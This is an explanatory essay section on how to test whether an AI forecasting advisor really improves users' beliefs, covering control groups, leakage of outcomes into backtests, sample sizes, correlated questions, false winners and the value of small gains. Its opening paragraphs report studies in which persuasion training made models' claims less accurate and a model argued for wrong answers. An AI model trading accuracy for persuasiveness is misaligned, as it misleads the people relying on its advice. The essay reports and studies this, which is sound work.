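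Methods that make AI more persuasive can also make it less truthful. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and better instructions raised it by up to 27%, mainly by getting the models to present more information. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. The experiments concerned political opinions, so they can't show how much less accurate a forecast would become, but they are a reason to worry whenever a developer trains a chatbot to be convincing.

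People learn to distrust an AI that they catch arguing for a falsehood. In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Users can catch such errors when they already know the facts, but an unjustified forecast of 95% for an event with a 50% chance is much harder to catch, because half the time the event happens and the forecast looks excellent.

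## How can a claimed gain be tested, and when does a small gain matter?

To test whether an advisor improves users' beliefs, researchers must compare what people believe after the advice with what they would have believed without it. They can ask people to forecast events that haven't happened yet, give them the advisor's help on a random half of the questions, and allow the same time and access to news on the other half. Once the outcomes are known, they score each user's final probabilities. They should score the advisor's own forecasts separately, because in the 2023 trial of AI assistants, people who used the more accurate assistant didn't reliably make more accurate forecasts.

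### What each comparison isolates

A gain over no advice shows that the advisor helps, but something much simpler might have helped as much. Researchers can check this by comparing the advisor's users with other groups given simpler help. The results below are invented.

| What users have besides their first estimate | Average Brier score of the final belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.200 |
| A second guess of their own, averaged with the first | 0.197 |
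| A sentence stating the base rate | 0.188 |
| The advisor | 0.180 |
| The advisor's forecast, which a computer averages with the first estimate | 0.176 |
| The current market price | 0.172 |

Here the advisor improves users' scores by 0.020. People who guess again without advice gain 0.003. People who read one sentence about how often such events happen gain 0.012, so the advisor adds only 0.008 to what a table of base rates could provide.

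The computer's average uses the same advice that users heard, so users lost the difference between 0.180 and 0.176 by weighting that advice badly. If they had beaten the computer, it would probably have been because they knew when to trust the advisor, or learned something from its reasons that wasn't in its number.

In this example the market price is more accurate than the advisor, so users who had access to the price would have done better to use it. The advisor could still help on questions that have no market, or its advice could add information to the price. Testing the second possibility requires a group that sees both. The price and the advice must date from the same moment, because ten days of news made a clear difference on ForecastBench.

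It is easy to leave out the group that gets no advice, as the 2023 trial did. It also helps to run a comparison that should find no difference, such as one between two groups that both get no advice. If it does find a difference, something is wrong with the method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a check of this kind, which compares two samples of answers from the same model.

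Some users should also consult the advisor without first writing down an estimate. If everyone has to write one down, the test may understate how much the advisor changes users' beliefs in ordinary life, whether those beliefs become more or less accurate.

Researchers should report calibration and resolution separately, because two advisors can produce the same gain in different ways. In the earlier example of an overconfident forecaster, an advisor who made her less extreme improved her score from 0.25 to 0.21. An advisor who doubled her resolution but left her overconfident would have produced the same improvement. A simple formula based on her record could replace only the first advisor, since it couldn't help her tell likely events from unlikely ones.

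### Why the questions must still be open

Waiting for events takes months, so developers often test forecasting systems on past events and try to hide everything published later. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that later information can easily leak through. When they searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to dates before December 2018, the results still gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only in the pandemic. The choice of questions can also reveal an answer. If a tester in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100 and already knows the answer, it must be "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test, and 10% in another, needed no real forecasting for reasons like this.

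A faint memory of the outcome is enough to spoil a test. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) consider a model whose memory moves its forecast part of the way to the outcome. Moving halfway halves the model's error, which removes 75% of its squared error. If its score without any memory were 0.20, half-remembering the outcomes of 6% of the questions would improve its average score by 0.009, about as much as many of the gains researchers are trying to measure.

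Developers often look for such leaks by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the training data ended, so the training data couldn't have included the outcomes. The check still flagged four of the models because they did better on the earlier questions, probably because their training data was legitimately more informative about the months just after it ended than about later ones. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't distinguish leaked answers from this legitimate advantage. Testing models on questions that haven't resolved yet avoids the problem.

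### How many questions a test needs

Suppose that the researchers want to detect an average improvement of d, and that the improvement varies from question to question with a standard deviation of s. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of independent questions. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, it comes to

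n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d².

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether the wording of a prompt, the request given to a language model, can improve its forecasts. One prompt combined several techniques from research on language models, including telling the model to reason step by step. It improved the Brier score by an average of 0.009 over 466 forecasts, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.134).

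With these numbers, the formula gives about 1,640 independent questions. With only 466 questions, a real improvement of 0.009 would have had a 32% chance of being statistically significant, so the result is weak evidence that the prompt does nothing. Because d is squared, detecting an improvement half as large would take four times as many questions.

If the researchers had used separate sets of questions with and without the prompt, they would have needed even more questions, about 5,000 in each set. The models' scores varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.16, mostly for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Comparing the two scores on the same question cancels much of this variation. A test with human users can get a similar benefit by giving every question to some people with the advisor and to others without it.

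### Why related questions count for less

The 466 forecasts came from several models answering the same 100 questions. If the prompt happened to suit a question, it probably helped more than one model, so the forecasts weren't independent. When m forecasts share a question and their improvements have a correlation of r, n forecasts are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Here m is about 4.7. With a correlation of 0.5, the 466 forecasts would be worth about 165, and with a correlation of 1 they would be worth 100. The chance of detecting an improvement of 0.009 would then fall to 14% or 11%.

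Questions can also resolve together. Twenty questions about the same ceasefire, each with a different deadline, may all depend on one decision in Tehran. If the improvements on them have a correlation of 0.5, the twenty provide less information than two independent questions. A test made up only of such groups would need more than 17,000 questions to match 1,640 independent ones.

Treating related questions as independent makes results look far more certain than they are. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error, which determines the margin of error. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a study which found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Evaluators can avoid this problem by treating each group of related questions as a unit when they calculate the margin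 of error. They should also group forecasts by the same person, since a user who trusts the advisor on one question will probably trust it on the next.

### How testing many systems produces false winners

Schoenegger and colleagues first compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. Even if no prompt had any effect, each would have a one in 40 chance of looking significantly better. If the 37 tests were independent, there would be about a 61% chance that at least one prompt would look significantly better by chance. In their simplest analysis, eight prompts were significantly better than the plain request before correction for the number of tests, and three were after it. In their main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and between models, no prompt was significantly better after correction.

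Even a prompt that really helps tends to look better than it is when it passes a significance test. In a test with 466 independent questions and a standard deviation of 0.13, an estimated improvement must be about 0.012 or more to be significant. A prompt whose true improvement is 0.009 passes only when chance raises its estimate to that level, and the estimates that pass average 0.016.

The follow-up experiment fits this pattern. Two of the prompts that had seemed to help, one to start from a base rate and one to reason step by step, had each improved the score by 0.016. When Schoenegger and colleagues combined them, the improvement was 0.007 and no longer significant. None of the 18 prompts in the follow-up was significantly better after correction. But the follow-up used the same 100 questions, so it wasn't a fully independent check, and mentioning base rates could still help modestly.

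Researchers can protect themselves by naming one main comparison in advance and testing any method that unexpectedly comes out ahead on new questions. If they run many comparisons, they have to correct for all of them. The software package *evalci* (2026) does this by default, so that users can't correct only for the comparisons they choose to report.

Competition between systems creates a further problem when many questions depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster who, before an evenly balanced election, picks one winner and bases every political forecast on that guess. If all the questions depended entirely on the election, an honest forecaster who said 50% would score 0.25, while the gambler would score 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, which is twice as bad, but if several systems gamble on different winners, one of them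 will rank first. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this because it rewards honesty only on average.

### Which decisions a better belief changes

If a good test finds a small gain, the value of that gain depends on what users do with their beliefs. For example, a shipping company might be able to pay a deposit for a contract worth $1 million if US strikes on Iran pause and nothing if they don't. It should pay if the probability of a pause is higher than the deposit divided by $1 million. With a deposit of $500,000, the threshold is 50%, so correcting the company's forecast from 80% to 70% is worth nothing because it would pay either way. If the deposit is $750,000, the threshold is 75%, and the same correction saves the company from a deal that would lose $50,000 on average.

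The statistician Mark Schervish connected such decisions to scoring rules in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). He showed that a proper score adds up the losses from decisions with every possible threshold, and that scoring rules differ in how much weight they give to each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. To see how this produces a squared error, let p be the best available probability, let the user state a higher probability q, and let the stakes be 1. She decides wrongly only if the threshold c lies between p and q, and the mistake then costs her c − p on average. Adding up these costs with a constant weight of 2 gives

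2 × ∫ (c − p) dc, from p to q, = (q − p)².

For a user who says 80% when 70% is right, the correctable error is 0.01. The error changes decisions only when the threshold for acting lies between 70% and 80%, which is a tenth of all thresholds. In those cases, the user loses an average of 5% of the stakes. A user whose thresholds all lie outside that range loses nothing.

The logarithmic score gives a decision with threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% gets about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50% (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026, *Every pooling rule has its world*). Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, argues that the right score for a belief depends on the decisions a person expects to face. A homeowner buying insurance cares a lot whether the chance of a fire is 1% or 0.01%, so the logarithmic score suits that belief fairly well. Someone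 deciding whether to take an umbrella rarely has a threshold below 5% or above 95%, and needs a score that puts more weight on thresholds near the middle.

A single average can hide these differences. Tammet and colleagues simulated a company that must decide which of an AI system's answers to send for human review. The company had two separate sources of evidence about whether an answer was faulty, and could either average their probabilities or combine them correctly. When a review cost half as much as the fault it would prevent, both methods led to the same decisions. When a review cost a fifth as much, the avoidable expense was 0.182 with averaging and 0.165 with the correct combination, a difference of about 10%. Researchers who know which decisions users face can report the gain at the thresholds for those decisions as well as the Brier score.

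*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) states that Schervish's result assumes people set the best threshold for the consequences they face. But a patient who is unsure how to weigh a side effect against a cure may not know her threshold, and a better probability alone won't be enough for her to decide what to do.

### Repeated bets and single choices

Small gains can become very valuable when someone uses them repeatedly and reinvests the proceeds. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how fast a gambler's money can grow. Suppose that a bettor knows an event has a probability of p, above 50%, and can bet on it at even odds. To maximize long-run growth, the bettor should stake a share 2p − 1 of the available money each time. The average growth in the logarithm of that money is then

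p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)).

If p is 54%, the best stake is 8% and the growth is 0.0032 per bet. After 1,000 independent bets, the typical bettor has about 25 times the original sum, but about one bettor in nine would still be behind through bad luck.

The growth of 0.0032 is also the improvement in the expected logarithmic score from saying 54% instead of 50%. The Brier score improves by 0.0016, less than 1% of 0.25. By the sample-size formula, a test would need about 4,900 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting this improvement. A gain too small for almost any experiment to detect could therefore be worth a fortune to a bettor. (Alexander's 54% was a different quantity, and a forecaster who matched it by saying 64% or 36% would achieve about twelve times as much growth per bet.)

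These profits disappear easily. If the bettor thinks the chance is 58% when it is really 54%, the formula gives a stake of 16%, and the money stops growing. Trading costs also reduce profits. If a contract that pays a dollar costs 52 cents instead of 50, the best possible growth over 1,000 bets drops from 25-fold to just over double, and at 54 cents there is no profit to make. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends tests with realistic trading costs and filters to exclude effects that are statistically significant but economically trivial. A bettor also needs 1,000 separate events that the market misprices by the same amount, and bets large enough to matter would push the prices towards 54 cents.

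The same knowledge is worth far less if the winnings can't be reinvested. Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but none of his winnings. With a 54% chance of winning at even odds, he expects to gain eight cents a week, or $80 after 1,000 weeks. Similarly, when an insurer or a hospital makes thousands of similar decisions, its gains often add up but don't compound, though they can still be large if each decision involves a lot of money.

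Someone who faces a choice only once has even less to gain from a change of four points. Moving from 50% to 54% matters only if the probability at which she would change her choice lies between the two, and even then the gain is at most 4% of the stakes. That is up to $40 when $1,000 is at stake, which may be less than the time spent asking for advice is worth, but up to $400,000 when $10 million is at stake.
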